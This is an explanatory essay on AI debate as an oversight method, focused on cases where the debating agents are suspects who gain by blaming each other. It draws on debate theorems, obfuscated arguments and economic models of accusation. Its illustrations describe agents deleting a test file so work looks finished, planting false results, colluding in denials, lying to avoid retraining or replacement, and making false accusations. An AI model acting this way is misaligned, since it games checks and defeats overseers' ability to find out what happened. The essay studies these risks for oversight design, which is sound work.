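# Adversarial debate as a way to find the truth when the debaters gain by accusing each other

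## How AI debate works and what changes when debaters can blame each other

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, who knows less than they do. The judge picks the winner, which earns a reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method on the theory that two systems competing to win will expose each other's falsehoods. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it similarly, as two powerful systems arguing about whether an AI output is correct. A harder case for the theory is a dispute about who did something wrong in which the debaters are the suspects, because each gains if the judge blames the other.

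Researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem in turn and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this technique, which aims to produce better answers, from debate before a judge, which is a way to supervise the systems that produce the answers.

### Why the judge needs help

Developers train language models partly by having people compare outputs and then moving the model toward the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and the system learns by imitation. Other tasks are beyond the person's ability, but success is easy to recognise, as when a robot does a backflip. In a third group, a person can neither do the task nor judge the result. OpenAI's *AI safety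 via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives as examples an agent that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

Rewarding work for how good it looks makes this worse. In *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers seem, and ends up buying lazy and incorrect physics. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute raise a similar worry in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company that gives an agent in a sealed datacentre research tasks that would each take a person five to fifteen days. The agent runs for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, which may contain false results that the agent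 included on purpose. A supervisor who has to redo the research to check it saves no time. Debate would add a second, equally capable system to find the flaw and show it to the supervisor. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate.

### The game of 2018

The simplest form of the game has five steps.

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
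3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, which means that one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Each agent therefore tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible.

The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggest awarding the debate to whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The model is then trained by self-play, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It debates itself many times, and the verdicts shape what it learns. After training, a user can stop at step 2, because the purpose of the debates is to produce an agent that gives a good opening answer.

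Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, and they treat whether it holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. If it does hold and one agent opens with a false answer, a competent opponent can expose the falsehood and win the judge's ruling. Irving and colleagues hope that all the game's equilibria will then be honest. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibria they hope for, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other has missed.

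"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers "Alaska". A judge who heard only this could not know whether a better destination exists. A second agent, Bob, answers "Bali", which gives the judge two places to compare, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind.

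The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may lack a fact that one of the agents can supply. The judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply. The agents also have to stick to the point in dispute. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line through the enormous tree of possible arguments about holidays, and it can stay short. Irving and colleagues make the same point formally, with a result from complexity theory about how hard a question such a game can settle. In the holiday example, the debate narrows from a comparison of two places to a question about passport processing times, which the judge can look up.

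Alice's remark about the passport is an objection, which is a claim that a step in the opponent's argument is false. Barnes and colleagues later made objections part of the formal rules of debate. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, and the other debater objects to them. The debater who made the claims concedes or challenges an objection, and the next round is only about one of the challenged objections. After enough rounds, the judge only has to rule on a narrow claim, and that ruling decides the debate.

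The narrow claim at the bottom of a debate has to be checkable, meaning that the judge can settle it from evidence that does not depend on either debater's word. Passport times are checkable, and so is a pixel in a game that OpenAI built for human players. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say whatever they like about it, but each may also reveal a single pixel, which nobody can fake. If Alice lies about the colour of some spot, Bob can win by revealing the pixel there. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she told the truth. OpenAI's staff played this informally and found that the honest player tended to win. Without the pixel, the judge would have little more than two people contradicting each other. Irving and colleagues give the limiting case, in which two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails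 because nobody ever reveals the coin.

### From objections to accusations

An accusation is a claim that another party did something wrong, whereas an objection concerns an argument. A debate about guilt isn't a different kind of contest from a debate about holidays because of its subject alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took detective stories with known solutions and had two language models argue for the guilt of two different characters. Each of 369 people read one of these exchanges and named the culprit. The models were advocates and did not appear in the story. Both had its full text and were instructed not to invent facts, so either could look for the answer in the same evidence, as in a debate about holidays.

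Even so, rhetoric swayed the verdicts. When Liu and colleagues added length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early framing of the case to one side's speeches, judgments shifted toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. They had kept only exchanges in which the device swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure applies to rhetoric selected for its effect. A debate between suspects has this weakness and others.

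One difficulty is private knowledge. Alice can catch Bob lying about passports because both of them can know about passports. If Bob lies about what he did while working alone, Alice may know no more than the judge, and so be unable to refute him. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing questions for their experiments. They wanted debaters to answer from an understanding of the problem, but a question about the odd behaviour of slinky springs caused trouble because debaters could cite videos of it without being able to explain it. They neither expected nor required debate to work where a debater can offer only observation. A suspect's account of its own conduct is also only an observation, and there is usually no video to support it.

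The suspect also cares about the verdict for reasons outside the argument. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) write an agent's total payoff as U = Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success at the official task, such as winning the debate, Ψ is anything else the agent wants from the exchange, and λ is the weight it gives to Ψ. In their example, a debater wins with a correct verdict while slipping the judge information about an unrelated matter. The example doesn't involve blame, but the formula fits a suspect well enough if Ψ stands for what happens after the verdict, such as retraining, loss of permissions or replacement by another model. The suspect is arguably worse for the judge, because a guilty suspect needs the verdict to be wrong, while the debater in the example can pursue its second aim and leave the verdict correct. How much today's AI agents care about such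 consequences depends on their training, but an agent whose reward falls when the judge blames it automatically has a stake in the verdict.

Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage of their debate game that it forces no one to lie. Each agent picks its own answer, so both can pick the true one and compete over who supports it better. A guilty suspect doesn't have this option, because its true answer is a confession, and confessing loses. The hoped-for equilibrium of two honest debaters therefore fails here, since the guilty one would do better by changing its strategy.

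Questions about conduct already come up in practice. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, the evaluation organisation METR listed what an investigation of such an incident should establish. The list includes which models took part and whether different running copies of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside investigators find these facts hard to establish even with full records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failure logs from 127 systems in which AI agents pass work to one another. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 percent. Newer methods may do better, but results like these make it natural to want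 to question the agents, or to have AI systems police one another, as some researchers propose.

### An illustration: the deleted test file

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, share a repository, where a software project's files are stored. Someone has deleted a test file, which automatically checks whether the program works. An agent might do this to make the work look finished, since a missing test cannot fail. Both agents had permission to delete files, and the repository's log records the deletion under an account they share. A judge questions both agents.

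There are four possible truths, and the agents' answers line up with them as follows.

| What happened | A, if honest | A, if it only wants to escape blame | Judge who must name one loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted the file | admits it | denies it | can be right |
| B deleted the file | denies it | denies it | can be right |
| Both had a part in it | admits its part | denies it | half right at best |
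| Neither did (a clean-up script erased it) | denies it | denies it | wrong either way |

In the last two rows, the rules exclude the correct verdict from the start. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge is told that exactly one player is making true claims. If both agents had a part in the deletion and both deny it, neither claim is true. If a script erased the file, both denials are true. The same assumption appears outside debate. *BLADE* (2026), a recent method for finding the culprit in failed multi-agent runs, is scored on how often it agrees with the one agent that annotators marked as responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to benchmarks that treat the cause of a failure as a single fixed answer, because annotators may reasonably disagree about which steps caused it.

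When the judge can only blame A or B, an agent that denies deleting the file also accuses the other. An innocent A may sincerely believe that B did it, because A knows it left the file alone and believes that only the two of them had access. If the clean-up script deleted the file, both agents can reason this way and make sincere but false accusations.

The obvious fix is to let the judge return all four verdicts (either agent alone, both or neither), but the game is then no longer zero-sum, because both agents benefit from a verdict of "neither" and are harmed by a verdict of "both". Two guilty agents can deny everything and blame the clean-up script. This would be collusion, where agents protect one another when their task is to check one another. Irving and colleagues saw a related danger in rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, since the two could agree on a consistent pair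 of lies. They want agents to be able to admit ignorance if they can successfully argue that it is justified, but in this case a guilty agent would have an incentive to make that argument.

The third column of the table shows a simpler problem. An agent that only wants to escape blame will deny the deletion whether or not it did it, so the judge may hear the same denial from a guilty agent and an innocent one. In the holiday debate, Alice could challenge a false answer one part at a time, but "I did not delete it" has almost no parts to challenge. The judge can press for detail, and a careless liar may make a mistake, but if a guilty agent says little, an opponent who wasn't watching has very little to attack.

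AI agents sometimes make false confessions even though they gain nothing by them, so confessions are a less reliable signal than they seem. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let 14 models reach a verified correct result, then falsely told the agents that their work had caused a later fault. The agents had no access to the facts that would have settled the matter. The share of runs in which the agent accepted at least part of the blame ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7 percent for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B. Another AI model scored the runs, and it agreed with experts in 85 percent of those the experts audited. The accusation came from a user, a colleague or a file in the project, never from a rival agent with something to gain. Because the accused work was always correct, the experiment cannot show how often a guilty agent would confess,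 which a judge would also need to know to decide how much weight to give a confession.

The judge's task becomes much easier if the platform also keeps a record, which neither agent can edit, of the commands each of them ran. The judge can then check the claim "B deleted the file". Like Alice's remark about the passport, A's accusation now gives the judge a place to look, and A's motive for making it hardly matters.

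## What the debate theorems guarantee when one side challenges the other

Theorists have proved several results about debate that depend on the kind of check that a record of the agents' commands allows. Their proofs cover objections to arguments, in games where the debaters care only about winning. For a dispute between suspects, the key factor is how much a debater loses by objecting to something true. A debater who wants to win has a reason to object only to real flaws if a false objection loses them the whole debate. If there is no penalty for false objections, the judge learns little from an objection.

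### One path through a very large argument

Irving and colleagues obtained their 2018 theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists roughly define a feasible computation as one that runs in polynomial time. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

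The number of turns determines which questions this judge can decide. With no debaters, it can answer only the questions it can work out alone. With one, it can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the solution to a large puzzle. With two, Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge runs a program H on the question q and both statements. Alice can win if some x satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) ("there is an x such that for every y ..."). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE.

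PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time, which is far more than the judge has. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state stays short.

Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle such a question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, a little over a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, because two true counts cannot add up to a false total. Bob names a half with a false count. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob again names a part with a false count, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about a single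 number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and never has to check the other billion.

If Alice's counts are all true, any objection Bob makes is false and loses him the debate. Whichever half he challenges is correct, so the path ends at a number that Alice is right about. Bob also loses if Alice lied about the upper half and he challenges the lower one, so he has to know where the lie is, not just that there is one. A debater with unlimited computing power always knows this, but a real one may not.

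### When the winning answer is false

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features, up to N each. The judge begins with correct probabilities for every possible world and updates them on each revealed feature. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

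Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features because the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check the feature and penalise the liar. The debaters therefore only choose which true facts to reveal.

A false answer can still win. If each debater may reveal N features, an honest debater can win by revealing everything relevant when the answer depends on N features or fewer, but with N + 1 the winning answer can in the worst case be as wrong as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether twenty features all equal 1, which they do, and each debater may reveal ten. The honest debater reveals ten ones, while its opponent reveals only irrelevant features. A judge who gives each of the ten hidden features an even chance of being 1 will put the probability of "yes" at 1 in 1,024.

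Kovařík and Carey call a question like this unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. They also describe unstable debates, in which each new fact can reverse the verdict, and distracting evidence, where a dishonest debater keeps raising problems that take its opponent several turns to explain away. They suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

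An innocent agent can easily face an unfair question. If it has to show that none of the twenty commands it ran deleted a file, and there is time to go through only ten, its accuser can prevent it from doing so by not mentioning the rest. The judge in the model makes this worse by ignoring that debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge would notice that the accuser never produced a command that deleted a file, although an accuser with access to the whole record would have produced one if it existed.

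### Challenging one step of a long task

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its debate game, the honest side needs to do little more work than the task itself takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the task. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see. Each answer has a probability because people do not always give the same one.

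In their example, a researcher wants a statistical summary of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and deciding which studies those are takes judgement.

1. Alice claims that following the instructions leads to "yes" with a probability of at least two-thirds. Bob disputes this.
2. At each step, Alice states the probability that the step comes out as "yes", given the steps before it.
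3. The debaters generate a random number together, in a way that neither can rig. This number and Alice's probability fix the outcome of the step.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step and claim that Alice has departed from the instructions.
5. If he does, the judge samples the disputed step many times, by asking people if the step calls for human judgement, and compares the average with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. Otherwise Alice wins.
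6. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability three-quarters. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins the debate if about three-quarters of them see the flaw, and Bob wins if only a third do.

A false objection therefore loses, and the judge needs to check only one step to see that it is false. Bob's motive makes no difference, because the raters assess the study without relying on his word. Staying silent is also risky for him, since Alice may win the debate on a false step he leaves unchallenged.

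The theorem also requires the task to meet a Lipschitz condition. If the probability of each answer people would give to the individual questions shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" may shift by at most K points, where K is a fixed number. Without such a limit, Alice could distort thousands of steps by amounts too small for the judge to detect and still reverse the conclusion. The judge's work grows with the square of K, so the method saves effort only on tasks where K is small compared with the number of steps.

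In a single run, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least three times in five, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins at most two times in five. This guarantee is modest, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The published formula is far from practical, because even with K = 1 it requires millions of samples of the disputed step.

One version of the method is for questions to which people always give the same answer. Alice writes out all her working, Bob points to the step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This version uses cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues had introduced to stop debaters from changing what they meant partway through a debate. One debater questions separate copies of the other, and the copies cannot communicate with each other, so a liar may contradict itself. Cross-examination is less useful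 against a flat denial, because every copy of a guilty agent can repeat it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want people to settle objections only during training. Once the system is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, but the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects, and no human checks whether his objection is right. Bob faces no immediate penalty for a false objection, so whether he holds back depends on what he learned in training. If he gains when someone rejects Alice's work, he can effectively veto it by objecting.

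### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice's full argument to exist in a form that people could check step by step if they had enough time. The 2018 game didn't require this, because the debaters broke down only the part in dispute. But when people tried debates like the 2018 game, they ran into the problem Bob has when he doesn't know which half of the primes to challenge.

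*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics puzzles before human judges. A dishonest debater could often break a false answer into many small claims, only a few of them false, without either side knowing which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including puzzles about icebergs and a ball on a string.

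To build such an argument, the dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts this claim, supports it with another chosen in the same way, and continues until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make its answer easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes but is extremely hard to factor. An honest debater says it has prime factors, and supports this with a mathematical test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these last two claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number,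 which neither debater can do. The dishonest debater can meanwhile say that the honest debater's proof also contains a mistake, but that it doesn't know where.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. A judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, and so give more weight to the failure to find a mistake in the proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano set out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around thirty claims when less than half of it had been written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100 percent and 96 percent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater.

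An obfuscated argument makes it hard to decide how heavily to penalise a false objection. Under the rules at the time, the judge assumed an argument was sound unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. This favours the dishonest debater, since an honest opponent has to guess where the flaw is and will usually guess wrong. But if the judge accepts "there is a mistake in there somewhere" as an objection, anyone can say it about any long argument at no risk. An agent can make the same kind of accusation by saying that something in another agent's five-hour session must have caused the fault, without naming a command the judge could look up.

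### Doubting a claim without naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) changed the challenger's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then chooses a part to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

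Alice earns a reward if Bob's probability for a claim disagrees with what his probabilities for its parts imply and she has correctly said whether it is too high or too low. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks, she can't show that he is far off, so she earns very little and Bob wins. Bob would be objecting falsely if he gave an unreasonably low probability to a part that Alice can show to be true. She can then pursue that part until human judgement contradicts him, and because the rewards grow from round to round, her gain at the end outweighs her earlier losses.

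Alice's argument also has to be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten parts fails is more fragile, with a ρ of 10.

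An honest Alice who has only fragile arguments loses, even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge cannot distinguish her from a liar with an equally fragile argument, and they describe it as erring on the side of safety. When the question is whether an agent did something wrong, fragile accusations fail if the accuser plays Alice, but an innocent agent who plays Alice may lose because its defence has many parts that all need to be true.

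The method first appeared in 2025, and the main theorem in an early version contained an error. The definition of stability used the probability of each part given the others, when it should have used each part's own probability. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the 2026 version includes their correction. Bob's workload is still a practical obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, the formula for his workload contains a factor of about a billion.

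### Sampling until a lie turns up

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one part at random, and the debate continues about that part alone. After a set number of rounds, a human checks the one small claim that remains.

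Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 published papers on some statistical method support it, and that a majority is enough. If the majority is actually against her, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support the method. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false claim, without reading any of the others. If she claims that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can then object that the argument is too fragile.

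For more complicated arguments, Bob solves a standard optimisation problem to decide how often to choose each part. The solution also gives the argument's fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how fragile it is. This equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate, so both protocols handle the same class of problems.

In each round, if the claim under discussion is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part, so over d rounds he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching the lie. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, he catches it in at least one of every 64 runs on average, and about 300 runs give him a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once. Checking every part would mean looking at about 970,000 claims if each claim had 99 parts. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run, so one loss is enough to identify a liar.

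A failed challenge does not by itself show that Bob did anything wrong, since he may lose 63 runs out of 64 against an Alice who is lying. A heavy penalty for each failed challenge would discourage the sampling that catches her, so penalties for false accusation need care. An objection about fragility is different because it follows from a calculation on Alice's stated answers and can simply be right or wrong.

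The new guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. In the earlier protocol, Bob has a winning strategy against each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, but it may be a different one each time. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In the October protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, and Bob uses the same method against every Alice. The researchers expect this to make training more stable, though their paper doesn't test it experimentally.

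The new guarantee also holds for every question. The older one holds only on average, so it allows wrong answers on a small fraction of questions, and these could be the incidents that a guilty agent most wants to hide.

The October paper also proves that the number of questions put to human judges cannot be reduced much further. If the best available argument has a fragility of ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that can only use human judgements needs on the order of ρᵈ of them, so no such protocol can check a very fragile argument with only a few judgements.

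### Which questions about past conduct a judge can settle

In all these protocols, the debate can end at a step the judge can settle. The proofs largely assume that the judge rules correctly on that step, and experiments are needed to measure how often real judges do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether their results can hold when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

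A complete log can supply such steps when the dispute is about what an agent did. But the judge could check whether agent B deleted the test file by searching the log, without any debate. Debate is more useful when the record is long and technical, for instance when the file disappeared because agent A changed a setting that a script read an hour later. B can explain how this happened, A can challenge one step, and the judge can rerun that step on a saved copy of the project.

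| Question about the deleted file | What the judge can consult | Can the judge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did B's session run the delete command? | a complete log that identifies each agent | yes |
| Did A's changed setting make the script delete the file? | a saved copy of the project, on which the script can run again | yes, if the copy reproduces the original conditions |
| Which agent was using the shared account? | a log that names only the account | no |
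| Did A ask B to delete the file in an unrecorded message? | the agents' own statements | no |
| Did B mean to hide a failing test? | B's actions and any recorded reasoning | only how the evidence looks to people |

Missing records differ from obfuscated arguments because more computing power might help a debater find a mistake in a long proof, but it cannot recover a message that nobody saved. The theorems generally assume that both debaters have the same question and access to the same source of answers, but two suspects may not. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with incomplete information as a possible extension of their model but don't analyse that case.

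Intent is harder to classify, because a judge can always ask people for an opinion. That was enough in the caffeine debate, where the instructions depended on whether people would see a flaw in a study. A debate can also establish fairly reliably whether most people would say B's actions look deliberate. But people may be wrong about why B deleted the file. Raters could agree that the deletion looked like a cover-up when B had misread an instruction.

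The theorems also make honesty the best way to win the debate, but a guilty agent may care more about something else. If it expects to lose everything once the judge learns the truth, losing the debate over a false objection adds nothing to its punishment, so it may lie for even a small chance of escape. Holland and colleagues showed that even a correct verdict does not control what else the debaters convey to the judge during the debate.

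None of the theorems guarantees a correct verdict when both debaters lie. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that debate assumes one debater is truthful, which is a poor assumption if both suspects helped to delete the file. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, had already developed ways to check a single system without an opponent, for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

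Guan and colleagues reduce the work this kind of check takes by rewinding the system to a saved state between questions, so its answer to one question cannot depend on the others. In a small test with an image classifier as the oracle, their checker made a median of about 76 queries, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million. The method fails if the system can store information where the rewind doesn't erase it, as a coding agent with access to outside files might.

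It would also work poorly in the case of the deleted file. Whether a session deleted anything can depend on a single line among thousands, so changing a tiny fraction of the record could reverse the answer. And if the deletion was never logged, the checker has nothing to compare the agent's answers with, however many times it rewinds.

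## Economic models of witnesses who gain by accusing

When no log shows who deleted the test file, the judge has to rely on what agents A and B choose to say. Courts and employers often face the same problem, and economists have modelled how much a decision maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision. In these models, rival parties inform the judge well if they can hide evidence but can't forge it. An accusation that rests only on the accuser's word is much less informative, and how much less depends largely on what the accuser would lose by making a false one.

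### Rival parties who can hide evidence but not forge it

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. The parties in their model provide verifiable information, meaning that a party may withhold a document from the judge, but anything it shows is genuine.

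A judge can sometimes learn the truth from one party alone. Suppose the judge knows that B wants to look innocent and has a recording of its own session. If B doesn't produce the recording, the judge can infer that it contains something bad, because an innocent B would have shown it. This inference requires the judge to know that the recording exists and what B wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties doesn't generally lead a judge to the truth if the judge lacks this knowledge or the sophistication to draw the inference, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

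*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the result that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it. If agent B deleted a file and agent A has a recording of B's session, A will show it, and the judge doesn't need to be shrewd. The condition can fail when both agents took part. If the only evidence is a conversation in which they agreed to delete the file, neither will produce it, because each would incriminate itself. If there is a separate recording of each agent, each can produce the other's, and the judge sees both.

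How much the parties disclose can therefore depend on whether each can reveal facts about its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two companies, each selling a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working for any given patient. Half the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the rest buy only if its chance of working is above 50 percent. Each company can publish a test that shows patients whether its own drug will work for them. If both publish, each sells to 34 percent of patients, and if neither does, each sells to 25 percent. If only one publishes, it sells to 20 percent and its silent rival sells to 40 percent. Silence is better for each company whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies could also publish tests of each other's drugs, each would want to, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

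An agent that can disclose only its own log is in the position of these companies. If agents A and B can read each other's logs, each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never leaves the judge less informed than collusion would, provided each party alone could reveal as much as all of them together. But they assume that nobody has private information when choosing what to reveal, and a guilty agent knows what its log contains.

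In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied how to pay investigators when the employer can't observe the effort they put into finding evidence and can only base pay on the final decision. Suppose the employer pays one investigator a bonus if the judge blames A. Once the investigator has evidence against A, looking for evidence that clears A can only put the bonus at risk. If the bonus is for clearing A, the investigator has no reason to look for incriminating evidence. Two advocates, one paid for each outcome, will together look for both kinds of evidence. In the model, this arrangement either produces more information than a single unbiased investigator or costs the employer less. *Partisan Advocates* later extended the model to contracts that pay for the information itself, and there too partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

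An employer can choose how much its advocates stand to gain, but it can't do this with suspects because they have a stake in the verdict before anyone offers them a reward. A guilty suspect already knows what happened, so it needs a reason to speak honestly rather than a reason to search for information.

### What an accusation is worth on its own

Neither argument for rival parties works if A could have forged the recording of B's session. An AI agent that can edit files can produce a convincing log, so it is only safe to assume that nobody forges evidence when the agents can't alter the records. Without such records, the judge has to decide how much to believe A's accusation.

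The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a witness is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. Suppose exactly one of two agents, A and B, deleted a file, and the judge starts with even odds. A accuses B with probability 0.9 if B did it and 0.6 if A did it, so the likelihood ratio of the accusation is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying even odds by 1.5 gives odds of 3 to 2, so the accusation raises the judge's belief that B is guilty only from 50 to 60 percent. If A always accuses B, regardless of who did it, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50 percent.

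| A accuses B if B did it | A accuses B if A did it | Likelihood ratio | Judge's belief that B did it, after the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 45% | 5% | 9 | 90% |

If A accuses B 90 percent of the time when B is guilty and 60 percent of the time when B is innocent, A's silence is more informative than its accusation. A stays silent 10 percent of the time when B is guilty and 40 percent of the time when B is innocent, so silence lowers the judge's belief that B is guilty from 50 percent to 20 percent.

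Accusations in both directions cancel out. If B behaves as A does, the chance that they accuse each other is 0.9 × 0.6 whichever of them is guilty, so a judge who hears both accusations is back at even odds.

Keeping the ratio above 1 is also hard, because if the judge gives A's word any weight, A has a reason to accuse B whether or not the accusation is true. A false accusation therefore has to leave A worse off than a true one would.

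### Making false accusations expensive

Suppose a false accuser gains G if nobody exposes the lie and loses L if somebody does, and the probability of exposure is q. The accuser expects to gain from lying only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which means q must be below G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, the accuser no longer expects to gain once the probability of exposure reaches 25 percent.

An accuser's gain depends on its situation. A guilty agent that expects the operator to retire it may gain 90 by shifting the blame, which raises the break-even chance of exposure to 75 percent. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the guiltiest accuser, because it has the most to gain.

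Raising L also deters honest accusers if the judge penalises every accusation it rejects. Suppose A saw B delete the file but has no proof, and expects the judge to reject its report with probability 0.3. With the same stakes as before, A's expected payoff from reporting B is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so it says nothing. If L is 90, A will report B only when the probability of rejection is below 0.1.

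Suppose, as in the last row of the table, that a penalty cuts false accusations from 60 to 5 percent and true ones from 90 to 45 percent. When A accuses, the judge can now be 90 percent confident that B is guilty. But when B is guilty, A stays silent more than half the time. Silence is also less informative, since it leaves the judge 37 percent confident of B's guilt instead of 20.

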